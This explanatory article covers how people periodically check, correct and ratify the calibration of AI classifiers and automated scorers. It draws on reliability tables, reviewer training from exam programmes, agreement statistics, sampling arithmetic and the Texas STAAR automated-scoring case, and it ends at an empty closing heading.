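# How people can periodically check, correct and ratify the calibration of AI systems

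## What calibration means and what people ratify

Calibration is the agreement between the confidences or scores a system attaches to its outputs and the outcomes or human verdicts they should match. The idea is older than AI. Meteorologists used it to check whether rain fell about 30% of the time when they had forecast a 30% chance, and engineers now apply it to models that sort documents, answer questions or grade the work of other models. People who run such a system rely on its numbers when they accept confident outputs, check doubtful ones more closely and plan for the errors they expect to miss.

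The agreement between a system's numbers and human verdicts can weaken as suppliers update models, the mix of cases shifts, and the people who judge the outputs change their minds or leave. So from time to time someone has to compare the numbers with new human verdicts and decide whether to keep the system's calibration, correct it or withdraw it. Ratification means making that decision based on the new comparison and writing it down.

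### Stated confidence and observed frequency

Take an invented insurer whose classifier sorts incoming claims into payable and not payable, with a confidence for each answer. Over one quarter it marks 1,000 claims "90% sure". Reviewers, meaning people who judge outputs against a written standard, go through all 1,000 and find 780 of the answers correct. A reliability table sets the two figures side by side, with a row for each level of confidence. The row for 90% looks like this:

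| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct, per reviewers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 12 points overconfident |

Chance does not explain a gap that large. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, the number correct in a batch of 1,000 would rarely fall more than about 20 below 900.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier has confidence calibration if, for every value $p$,

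$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

To get one number for a whole system, analysts group its outputs into $M$ bands of confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of outputs in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. If the insurer's classifier handled 4,000 claims that quarter, the row above adds 1,000/4,000 × 0.12 = 0.03 to the sum.

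A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidences don't help anyone find its errors. One that marked each of those 1,000 claims "78% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidences would be useless for picking out the 220 wrong answers. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) reports a real case, in a classifier of business transactions whose answers people corrected. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's own confidence scored 0.662. Refitting the confidences repaired their calibration but raised the score only to 0.672, while a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer reached 0.845. An insurer that wants to send doubtful claims to people therefore has to check the ranking as well as the reliability table.

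### When the outcome arrives by itself

A rain forecast can be checked against a gauge within hours. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) reported an experiment in which fourteen National Weather Service forecasters in St. Louis made 771 sets of forecasts between November 1972 and March 1973. Each set covered a twelve-hour period, twenty gauges supplied the outcomes, and 0.01 inch or more counted as rain. The forecasters' average probability of rain at a point in the area was within 0.002 of the observed frequency of 0.227. Matching averages is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the forecasts were also fairly close to the observed frequencies at each probability level, with low forecasts slightly too high and high ones slightly too low. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*,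 Murphy and Winkler (1977) also concluded, from operational and experimental programmes across the United States, that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities.

The same St. Louis forecasters did much worse on a related question. Asked for the probability of rain at one or more of the twenty gauges, they gave 0.240 on average, but rain fell somewhere in the area in 0.332 of the periods. Rain somewhere has to be at least as likely as rain at any single gauge, yet in 59 sets they gave it a lower probability than their highest forecast for a single gauge, and in 689 sets they gave it the same probability. Confusion over the definition may have contributed. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters that Winkler and Murphy examined, only 40.1% preferred the official meaning of a rain probability (rain at a point), and 35.6% preferred rain somewhere in the area. Murphy and Winkler (1973) concluded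 in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that a forecaster who works from a different definition will probably arrive at a different probability. A forecast of about 0.24 was well calibrated for rain at a single gauge but nine points too low for rain somewhere in the area, so people had to agree on which event the forecast referred to before they could check it.

### When people are the only reference

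People have to judge whether an ambiguous insurance clause covers a burst pipe, whether a summary leaves out something material, or whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. Their verdicts become the reference labels for measuring AI systems on these tasks. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain will see dry gauges even if nobody planned an audit, but nothing contradicts a claims classifier until reviewers check its decisions. The reviewers' verdicts are only as good as the standard they apply. These systems need ratification because someone has to arrange the evidence and someone has to answer for the standard behind it.

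When reviewers disagree, the choice of standard matters. Baan and colleagues used sentence pairs on which 100 people each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They considered an ideal classifier that reproduced the split of votes exactly, giving an answer 60% if 60 of the 100 people had chosen it. Measured against the majority verdict, this classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, so it looks underconfident. The pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had split on them, which makes 0.25 an extreme figure, but the effect will appear to some degree wherever reviewers disagree.

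Suppose 60 of the insurer's 100 reviewers would pay a certain claim. A confidence of 60% is right if it should predict how reviewers will vote, but too low if it should predict the verdict that the company's rules give after a senior adjudicator has settled the matter. People have to choose between those readings, because the choice can't be made statistically, and they ratify it along with the number.

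### Scores against a human standard

Many systems return pass or fail, or a mark from 1 to 5, instead of a probability. For these systems, calibration has its other sense, which is that the scores match those reviewers would give under the written standard. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes agreement, or whether two judges assign the same categories, from probability calibration, or whether events given a confidence of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. A system can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

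The human-standard sense matters most for automated scorers, which are models that grade another system's outputs (often called LLM judges). Suppose the insurer adds a scorer that passes or flags each of the classifier's answers. Its true-positive rate is the share of real errors it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound answers it flags. In Jarmak's worked example, a scorer flags 32 of 40 defects and 12 of 80 sound items, so the rates are 80% and 15%. The net detection rate is the difference between them, here 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table applies these rates to the insurer's 1,000 claims and compares the results with those of a scorer that passes everything.

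| Scorer | Flags among 220 errors | Flags among 780 sound answers | Agreement with reviewers | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78% | 0 |
| 80% and 15% | 176 | 117 | 84% | 0.65 |

The useless scorer is six points behind the useful one on plain agreement with reviewers. Most answers are sound, so a scorer can agree with reviewers most of the time without catching any errors.

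Reviewers differ among themselves, so a system's agreement with them also needs to be judged against their agreement with each other. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports how closely an automated proof checker agreed with human labels, alongside how closely two human annotators agreed with each other. The paper's standard explicitly accepts a proof whose only fault is a slip of notation and rejects one with a substantive error.

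### One full cycle

For the insurer, a round of ratification could run as follows.

1. Claims experts write the standard: what makes a sorting correct, with borderline examples.
2. Someone draws a sample, which includes ordinary claims that nobody has disputed, and freezes the classifier's version, settings and answers.
3. Reviewers judge the sampled claims blind, without seeing the classifier's answer or its confidence.
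4. An analyst compares the verdicts with the classifier's output and fills in the reliability table. If an automated scorer is in use, the analyst works out its true-positive and false-positive rates too.
5. The team diagnoses any gap. Overconfidence on all claims calls for a different remedy from overconfidence on water damage alone.
6. They correct what they found, for instance by refitting the probabilities so that "90%" becomes something near 78%, or by rewriting a rule that reviewers read in different ways.
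7. A named person signs off: keep, correct or withdraw.
8. The same person sets the date of the next check and lists the events that would bring it forward.

The proof-checking study froze its prompts, settings, outputs and sampling before anyone looked at the human labels, so nobody could adjust the checker to match them. Jarmak would have the sign-off record include the versions of the scorer and the standard, the threshold, the output and the human label, because otherwise nobody can later say why a rate changed. She would reopen the work when the domain, standard, response format or model generation changes.

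The insurer signs a statement such as "Judged by the March rules, this version of the classifier is right on about 78% of the claims to which it used to assign 90% confidence, and from today it will assign them 78%." This is narrower than certifying that the classifier works, and it doesn't cover new versions of the model.

Some reviewers see an automated label before choosing their own. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a framework for testing AI applications, reviewers see the label that an automated scorer suggests, but they must pick from the standard's own options instead of simply approving or rejecting the suggestion. The design aims to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Auditing a suggestion may well make labels more consistent, but it is a weaker way to check calibration because reviewers see the suggestion before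 forming their own view, even when they have to choose from a list.

### Approving outputs and ratifying the system

Many organisations already have a person approve each output before it takes effect, but the log of approvals is not a running check on calibration, because each approval settles only one claim. When people ratify calibration, they decide how far they may rely on the classifier's numbers over the coming months. That decision leaves any particular claim open, since, as Jarmak notes of automated scorers, calibration does not certify that every accepted output is correct.

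Careless approvals can still make a ratification unreliable. Suppose the insurer's staff see each of the 1,000 answers with "90% sure" beside it, never overturn a correct one, and catch only half of the 220 errors. They then approve 890 answers. If the log of approvals is used to measure accuracy, the classifier appears to be 89% correct against a stated 90%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated when it is twelve points overconfident. Refitting the probabilities to this log would leave nearly all of that overconfidence in place.

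*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies how a confidence threshold and a review budget should divide work between machine and people. It assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that reviewers are always right, lists both assumptions as limitations, and says that extending the framework to imperfect reviewers should be straightforward. That may be true of the mathematics of thresholds. In the insurer's case, though, the reviewers' failure to catch errors hides the miscalibration, so anyone who assumes the reviewers are accurate will tend to conclude that the probabilities are fine. The reference labels therefore must not include rubber-stamped approvals, which are given without checking the output closely enough to catch an error. The simplest way to exclude them is to use a separate blind sample.

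### What can move between checks

A quarter later, before anyone has applied the correction, the 90% row shows 740 out of 1,000, down from 780. The classifier may have got worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter and rejected 40 answers they would have passed in the spring. If the insurer has meanwhile handed the counting to an automated scorer, a change in the scorer could also have caused the drop. A falling score alone does not show whether the system, the automated scorer or the reviewers have drifted.

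*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how the ambiguity arises in ordinary practice. A model scores a product's interactions, a dashboard tracks the average score, and a team gets an alert when it falls. The scorer runs on a supplier's servers, and an unannounced update can change its scores while the product stays the same. Li's remedy relies on anchor items, a fixed set with frozen human labels that the current scorer rescores at intervals. A worse product cannot alter those items, so a change in their scores points to the scorer.

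A scorer can also become less accurate because the cases change, even if the scorer itself does not. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, ran automated scorers over streams of 500 turns from shopping-chatbot conversations and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies after item 214. In one configuration, the model and its prompt stayed the same, but the median error against the human marks rose from 0.37 to 0.66 on a five-point scale after the change. They call this judge drift, although only the incoming cases had changed. Their setup gave the system immediate human marks for every item, which the insurer would not have.

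Drift is harder to detect in the reviewers than in the other two, because people measure the other two against them. If claims staff become stricter after a fraud scandal, the classifier's measured accuracy falls and the scorer's agreement with the staff may fall too, even though nobody has changed the software.

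## Setting the human standard and choosing reviewers

Reviewers who understand the task differently will distort every figure based on their verdicts. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gives an example in an October 2026 opinion article for the Hindustan Times. A public-service chatbot explains correctly who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Someone with authority over the service has to decide what the answer is for and write it down before the reviewers start, because more careful reading would not settle the disagreement.

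### Writing the standard

Two reviewers are more likely to apply a standard the same way if it gives the output's purpose, the conditions for passing and failing, and examples from near the boundary, and if it requires them to write a reason for each failure. The insurer's page on burst pipes might look like this.

| Part of the standard | Entry for burst pipes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Staff use the classifier's answer to decide whether to pay without further enquiries |
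| Pass | The policy wording and the documents in the file support the answer |
| Fail | The answer conflicts with a clause or with a document in the file |
| Cannot judge | The file lacks a fact that would settle the claim; the reviewer names it |
| Boundary example | A pipe dripped for two months, then burst. The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. "Payable" passes if the burst caused the damage and fails if the drip did |
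| Reason for a failure | The clause and the fact, e.g. "Gradual-damage exclusion; plumber found the floor already rotten" |

Reviewers interpret words such as "thorough" differently. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a school-test rubric that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised line read "Response includes the required concept and provides two supporting details". Changes of this type improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. Higher agreement doesn't show that the scores became better, though. Under the revised line, every rater would give the mark to an answer that had the required concept and two supporting details but also contained a false statement.

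Boundary examples need as much care as the rules. ETS, the American testing organisation, advises in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) that several experts should reach a true consensus on the score of each example. It also recommends including examples of odd responses, so that raters know how to score them or when to pass them to someone more expert. The notes on an example matter too, because a bare label of "fail" leaves each reviewer to guess which feature caused it. In an experiment with English examiners, *Tools for the trade* found that the way example scripts were tied to the mark scheme changed how harshly the examiners marked.

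Written reasons show when a reviewer's verdict is right by luck. Suppose a reviewer fails a "payable" answer because the photographs are blurred, when the real problem is that the policy had lapsed. The verdict is correct, but the same reviewer will pass a "payable" answer on the next lapsed policy if the photographs are sharp.

### How exam programmes prepare markers

Exam bodies have long needed many markers to apply one standard, and they publish their methods. Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020), guidance from England's exams regulator, divides the preparation into four phases. Markers first learn the software, then read the mark scheme alongside real answers without seeing the official marks. In the third phase, they practise marking answers and immediately see the official mark with a written explanation. They must read the explanation even if their own mark was the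 same, because they may have reached it for the wrong reasons. A team leader also gives personal feedback, ideally within 24 hours, while the marker still remembers the reasoning. In the final phase, the marker takes a test set and starts live marking only if the marks fall within an agreed tolerance. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), every examiner must still mark a sample of real student answers to the required standard before starting.

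Senior examiners set the official marks. At the exam board OCR, they meet a few days after an exam and all mark the same scripts, which the other examiners then use for practice.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) documents a similar system for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test of American pupils. NCES provides 200 sample responses for each question, and a committee of educators and subject experts reviews the training sets drawn from them. NCES's *Training Packets* lists what each scorer receives: the question, the scoring guide, "anchor papers" that illustrate the scores, practice sets and qualifying sets. (Anchor papers differ from the previous section's anchor items, which detect a change in a scorer.) NCES's *Practice Sets* explains that scorers mark 10 to 12 papers independently, including some on the border between two scores. The trainer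 counts how many people gave each score and may ask someone to explain theirs before giving the correct one. Trainers and supervisors also keep notes on all scoring decisions and on refinements to the guide.

For the more demanding questions, scorers must then qualify individually. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers. Scorers must match the official scores exactly on 90% of papers for two-point questions, 80% for three-point questions and 70% for questions with four to six points. A scorer who falls short may work on probation, train further or leave the team for that question. These pages date from 2008, but an AI team could copy the procedure almost unchanged.

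A qualifying test of twenty papers is rough, because someone who would agree with the experts on 80% of papers in the long run still has about a one-in-five chance of agreeing on at least 18 of the 20. The mix of items matters more than their number. A reviewer who never fails an output would score about 96% on a set in which 4% of outputs are faulty, but only 50% on a set of ten sound and ten faulty ones. NCES and ETS both want qualifying sets to cover the range of scores, and for pass/fail work this means including plenty of failures, however rare they are in practice.

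### Choosing reviewers

Experts still need this training. ETS (2010) wrote that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient", because raters also have to learn the scoring procedure for the particular test. Training can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise. One programme described in ETS's later guidance required raters to have a college degree, but not in the subject, so the training materials supplied the background knowledge for each question.

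Experts and ordinary users also notice different faults. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed domain experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and asked them to write criteria for judging a model's answers. They collected criteria for the same tasks from five language models. The experts wrote fact-based criteria aimed at preventing misconceptions, often as soon as they had read the prompt. Lay users cared more about usability and presentation, and the models produced procedural checks on whether an answer had met the immediate requirements of the task. After seeing the outputs, all three groups wrote criteria about features that were already there. (People's criteria also shifted between the two stages, a problem for any standard that has to last.)

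The study covers only two fields, but it suggests an order of work. Experts should draft the standard before they see any outputs, since nothing in an answer that omits a deadline would prompt them to require one. Affected users should then try to act on some outputs and report where they get stuck. Once the rules are clear, trained raters can do most of the judging. For the insurer, claims experts would define a correct decision, and policyholders would judge whether they could understand the letter explaining it. The insurer should record these two verdicts separately, because averaging them could let a clear letter make up for a wrong decision.

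### How many reviewers, and who settles disputes

Using several reviewers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three people each judge 90% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on about 97%. ETS says that additional ratings almost always make the final score more reliable. Even a programme that plans to use one rating per response needs at least two per response on a representative sample to estimate how reliable the single ratings are.

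A majority vote takes little effort and works well when one reviewer has overlooked a date. It works less well when two reviewers share a poor reading of the rules and outvote a third who has a good one. In adjudication, a senior reviewer decides the disputed item by the written standard, and the ruling can become a new boundary example. The drawback is that the reference labels then depend on one person's reading of the standard.

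ETS describes several ways to combine ratings after adjudication. Some programmes keep only the senior rating, but in one of ETS's case studies, averaging all three scores was the most accurate and reliable method. Averages suit marks on a scale better than pass/fail verdicts. Under any rule, keeping the original verdicts and reasons lets others see how much the adjudicator had to settle. A short record is enough. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, reports that annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items in one set of financial questions and that one item went to adjudication.

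Many published studies that use human reviewers omit details another team would need to repeat the evaluation. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 such details and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper reported seven of the 20.

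| Detail of the human evaluation | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
| Guidelines given to reviewers | about 50% |
| A figure for agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| How they resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of judgements | 22% |

Among papers that reported more than one reviewer, only 51% gave an agreement figure. Where papers explained how they settled disputes, majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and a consensus process (17%). The median number of reviewers was three, but no paper set its sample size with a power analysis, the usual way to calculate how large a sample needs to be. An earlier, much smaller survey, *LongEval* (2023), found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries reported agreement between reviewers and nine supplied their instructions or interface. The two surveys'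 samples differ too much to show a trend.

The survey's coders show how much work a shared standard takes. They trained for three weeks on a codebook that two lead authors had already revised over four rounds. They coded ten papers, discussed the differences, and coded five more. Their average agreement with the lead authors was still only 81% on yes/no questions about whether a paper mentioned something.

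### Disagreements over values

Mei and colleagues warn that an agreement figure can mix real differences of opinion with confusion caused by unclear instructions. These call for different responses, so Tallam would have teams diagnose a disagreement before resolving it by averaging or voting. If a reviewer missed a date, the verdict needs correcting. If the standard omitted the deadline, it needs rewriting and earlier batches need rechecking. If the user's question lacked essential context, the system should have asked for it.

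The remaining disputes can be about priorities. In Tallam's example, a customer-service bot could offer an immediate refund or suggest troubleshooting first. Two reviewers may agree on every fact and on what the standard means, yet still disagree because one gives more weight to the customer's time and the other to the company's costs. A majority vote among contractors would then set the company's refund policy by accident. The company's managers should make that choice, and the standard should record it as a policy decision, not as a fact about quality.

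Written reasons help to identify these cases. One test is to show each reviewer the other's reason and the relevant line of the standard. Reviewers who overlooked something will usually change their verdict, and reviewers who read the line differently will argue about its wording. If both accept the facts and the wording but still disagree, the dispute is probably about values. The people with authority over the service may also decide to leave the matter open. In that case the label should record the split, as with the insurance claim that 60 of the 100 reviewers would pay.

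### Cohen's kappa when failures are rare

Teams often summarise agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

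Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs, each fails four, and they never fail the same one.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 92 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 0 |

They agree on 92 items, so $p_o = 0.92$. By chance they would both pass 0.96 × 0.96 of the items and both fail 0.04 × 0.04, which gives $p_e = 0.9216 + 0.0016 = 0.9232$. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.9232}{1 - 0.9232} \approx -0.04.$$

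The reviewers agree on 92% of items, which is slightly less than expected by chance. Kappa is also unstable here. Each reviewer failed four outputs, with none in common. If they had shared one failure, kappa would have risen to 0.22, and with two it would have risen to 0.48. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, describes the same instability in its quality ratings, where one category dominated. The study's kappa was 0.91 for a count whose values were well spread over their range.

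Researchers disagree about which measure of agreement to trust. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which two companies' AI models failed and found that the stages matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases. Nearly all the failures came at the first stage, so chance would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.29. The paper calls kappa the more honest figure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* omits kappa because its validation sets were lopsided by design, and relies on raw agreement and two adjusted measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

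For the two reviewers above, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91. Both values look excellent, even though the reviewers never agreed on a failure. If the purpose of the review is to find failures, the full table is more useful than any of these coefficients, because it shows that eight outputs received a fail from at least one reviewer and none received a fail from both.

In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a program to insert faults into records of simulated household tasks and label each fault. Three raters then checked a sample of the labels without seeing each other's verdicts. Of 470 verdicts, 98.1% confirmed the label as accurate, the other nine were "uncertain", and none was "inaccurate". Raw agreement was 90% to 100% where raters had seen the same records. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 across sessions. Zuniga and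 colleagues attribute the low values to nearly all the verdicts being the same, and treat raw agreement as the main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound.

They are right about why kappa fell, but raw agreement is weaker evidence than they take it to be. The program had made the changes itself, so its labels were right by construction, including those on the 46 fault-free records that served as controls. A rater who pressed "correct" every time without looking would have made no mistakes and agreed perfectly with anyone who did the same. The nine uncertain verdicts all concerned two of the five types of fault, which suggests that the raters did look. But the audit contained no wrong labels, so neither statistic could show whether the raters would have caught one.

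### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Agreement statistics measure how consistently people label, but reviewers can be consistent and wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this argument about automated scorers, which it says should be chosen for their accuracy against the truth, not their agreement with another source of labels. This is harder with human reviewers because there is often no other reference to check them against. Tallam points out that five reviewers who follow the same incomplete rule will agree very well and all be wrong. In the chatbot example, reviewers using a standard that covered only eligibility would have unanimously passed an answer that made people miss the deadline.

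Shared mistakes also limit how much extra reviewers can reduce errors. Take the three reviewers who are each wrong on 10% of items, and suppose that half of their errors come from a clause they all misread. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of items, compared with 2.8% if all the errors were independent. Adding a hundred reviewers who misread the clause in the same way could not bring the figure below 5%.

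Training can make this worse because practice sets and qualifying tests teach reviewers to match the senior staff. If the senior staff have misread a clause, everyone who qualifies will have learned the mistake, and an applicant who reads the clause properly may fail the test. This is a reason to have people outside the senior group check the official answers and explanations before training starts.

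Adjudication also misses shared mistakes if only disputed items reach the senior reviewer. The insurer could ask a claims lawyer who didn't help write the standard to judge a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. It could also compare its labels with later events that don't depend on its own reviewers, such as successful appeals and court rulings. Appeals are a skewed sample because few people contest a payment in their favour, but several successful appeals on the same clause would be good evidence that the reviewers had agreed on the wrong answer.

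## Choosing which outputs to check, and how many

Reviewers rarely have time to judge every output, so someone has to choose a sample. To find and fix mistakes, reviewers should look where mistakes are most likely, but measuring how often the system is wrong requires giving every output a known chance of selection. Teams get misleading figures when they search for mistakes and then report the share they found as the system's error rate.

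### Random, stratified and uncertainty-based samples

In a simple random sample, every output is equally likely to be selected, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole batch without anyone having to guess where the errors are. But reviewers spend most of their time on correct outputs when errors are rare, and they may see only a few cases from a small but important group.

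Stratified sampling lets a team check enough outputs from small groups. The team divides the outputs into groups, draws at random within each, and weights each group's result by its share of the total. If water damage makes up 5% of the insurer's claims and the error rate on those claims jumps from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate rises by only one point. A random sample of 456 claims would include about 23 water-damage claims. Sampling 200 water-damage claims separately would make the jump obvious.

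Li reports the same dilution in a partly simulated test. Quality fell on only one topic, in a way that a cheap automated scorer missed, and a stronger model rescored a sample of the items. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild fall, even when the stronger model rescored 30% of items, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it on the same budget.

Uncertainty-based sampling sends reviewers the outputs with the lowest confidence. Reviewers find many errors per hour if less confident outputs are more likely to be wrong, but they learn little about the outputs they don't check. Suppose the insurer's 4,000 claims for the quarter divide like this:

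| Classifier's confidence | Claims | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| High | 3,600 | 360 | 10% |
| All | 4,000 | 520 | 13% |

Reviewers who check only the 400 doubtful claims find 160 errors. The insurer could report an error rate of 40%, which is about three times the true rate. It could also assume that the unchecked claims are right and report 160 errors in 4,000, or 4%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Either way, it misses the 360 errors among the confident claims, including 220 among those marked "90% sure". Neither figure would change if the classifier became worse on confident claims next quarter.

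Checking only the outputs that an automated scorer flags causes a similar problem. Reviewers can count the false alarms, but they never see the errors the scorer missed, so they can't work out its true-positive rate.

Reviewers can correct the estimate by also checking a random sample of the confident claims. If they check 360 of the 3,600, they should find about 36 errors, or 10%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%, with a margin of about three points either way. Pooling the 196 errors found in 760 claims without weighting would give 26%. To apply the weights, the insurer has to record why it selected each claim.

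More complex rules for choosing items may not improve the estimate. Li cites a 2026 proof by Sfyraki and Wang about one common way of estimating an average from automated scores and a few trusted labels. It shows that, in large samples, favoring uncertain items is no better than sampling at a fixed rate. In Li's comparison, a rule that requested a second score whenever the cheap score was near a boundary found the fault only by rescoring so many items that it cost 87% to 89% as much as rescoring everything.

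### How Texas chooses answers for human scoring

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on its state school tests, STAAR, since December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state built the engine from 3,000 answers that had each received two rounds of human scoring. Officials expected to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

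The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts. People scored 28.2% of them, for three reasons.

| Why an answer went to a person | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual vocabulary or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

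The low-confidence rule picks out roughly the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence. More than a tenth went to people because the state ran two versions of the engine, one built on earlier tests and one retrained on the new answers, and sent an answer to a person if either version gave it low confidence. Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final. Two people read every essay that reaches this stage, and a quarter of the short answers get a second reading.

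The random draw is the best evidence of the engine's accuracy. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. On essays, which were scored on scales of up to four or six points, exact matches ranged from 49% to 61%, and most of the other scores were one point apart. The state and its supplier, Cambium Assessment, provided these figures. They used part of the random draw to retrain the engine, but agreement was similar on answers they had held back from the retraining.

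The draw also showed that the engine scored some items too high and others too low. On one question for eight- and nine-year-olds, it gave 0.91 points on average, while people gave 0.81. For spelling and grammar in the same year's essay, it gave 1.39, while people gave 1.54.

The random draw left out answers that fixed rules had already scored zero, so human scorers never saw them. The rules gave zero to 4.7% of essays for having eight words or fewer and to 3.9% for mostly copying the passage or the question. These rules may well be right nearly every time, but people could test them by scoring a few hundred of the automatic zeros.

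School districts can also ask for a human to rescore a test. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The latest reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of the requests. Those changes affected less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests.

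Neither the 21% nor the 0.5% measures the engine's error rate. Districts choose the tests they think deserved a higher score, and they pay $50 for each one that comes back unchanged. The 21% therefore covers only tests that somebody already suspected, and the 0.5% leaves out every error that nobody queried. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that a review cannot lower a score, so the 0.5% also leaves out every score that was too generous.

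The success rate also depends on which tests districts choose to submit. In 2025, when they submitted a third as many, about 28% of the scores rose. The state has since begun to rescore essays automatically, at no charge, when a student is one point short of the next performance level, and an official in one district said it had submitted students who were two points short instead. Results also vary between districts. In Dallas, 34% of more than 5,100 scores rose in 2026, while KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports 24% of 597 for Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City. There, 133 of 452 tests in the lower grades changed, but only 11 of 145 high-school tests did.

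Computers had originally scored 58% of the tests whose scores were raised, and people had scored 42%. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so they account for more than their share of the raised scores. This doesn't show that people score worse than computers, because they receive the answers that are hardest for computers to score, and the districts' requests are not a random sample.

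A different correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students credit for typed entries of a word, number or phrase, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine was not involved. Experts look each year for entries that deserve credit but don't fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". Marking a larger random sample by those rules would have repeated the mistake.

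### How many outputs to check

Texas has tens of thousands of randomly chosen answers for each question. Most teams can afford a few hundred. For a simple random sample, the number needed to estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, at 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

If the insurer expects an error rate near 5% and wants to know it to within two points, it needs

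$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456.$$

Halving the margin of error to one point takes four times as many claims, about 1,825. The size of the whole batch hardly matters, since the insurer would need 456 claims from a batch of four million and about 410 from a batch of 4,000. The figure of 456 is for estimating one error rate, so if managers want the same precision for each of five types of claim, reviewers have to judge about 2,280 claims.

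A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so an error-free sample of 300 still allows a true error rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of outputs checked. A claim that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong therefore needs about 3,000 checks with no errors.

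This arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean outputs allow a true rate of about 2%. (Seeded errors, which a team plants among ordinary outputs, can measure how many the reviewers catch.)

### Correcting for an imperfect automated scorer

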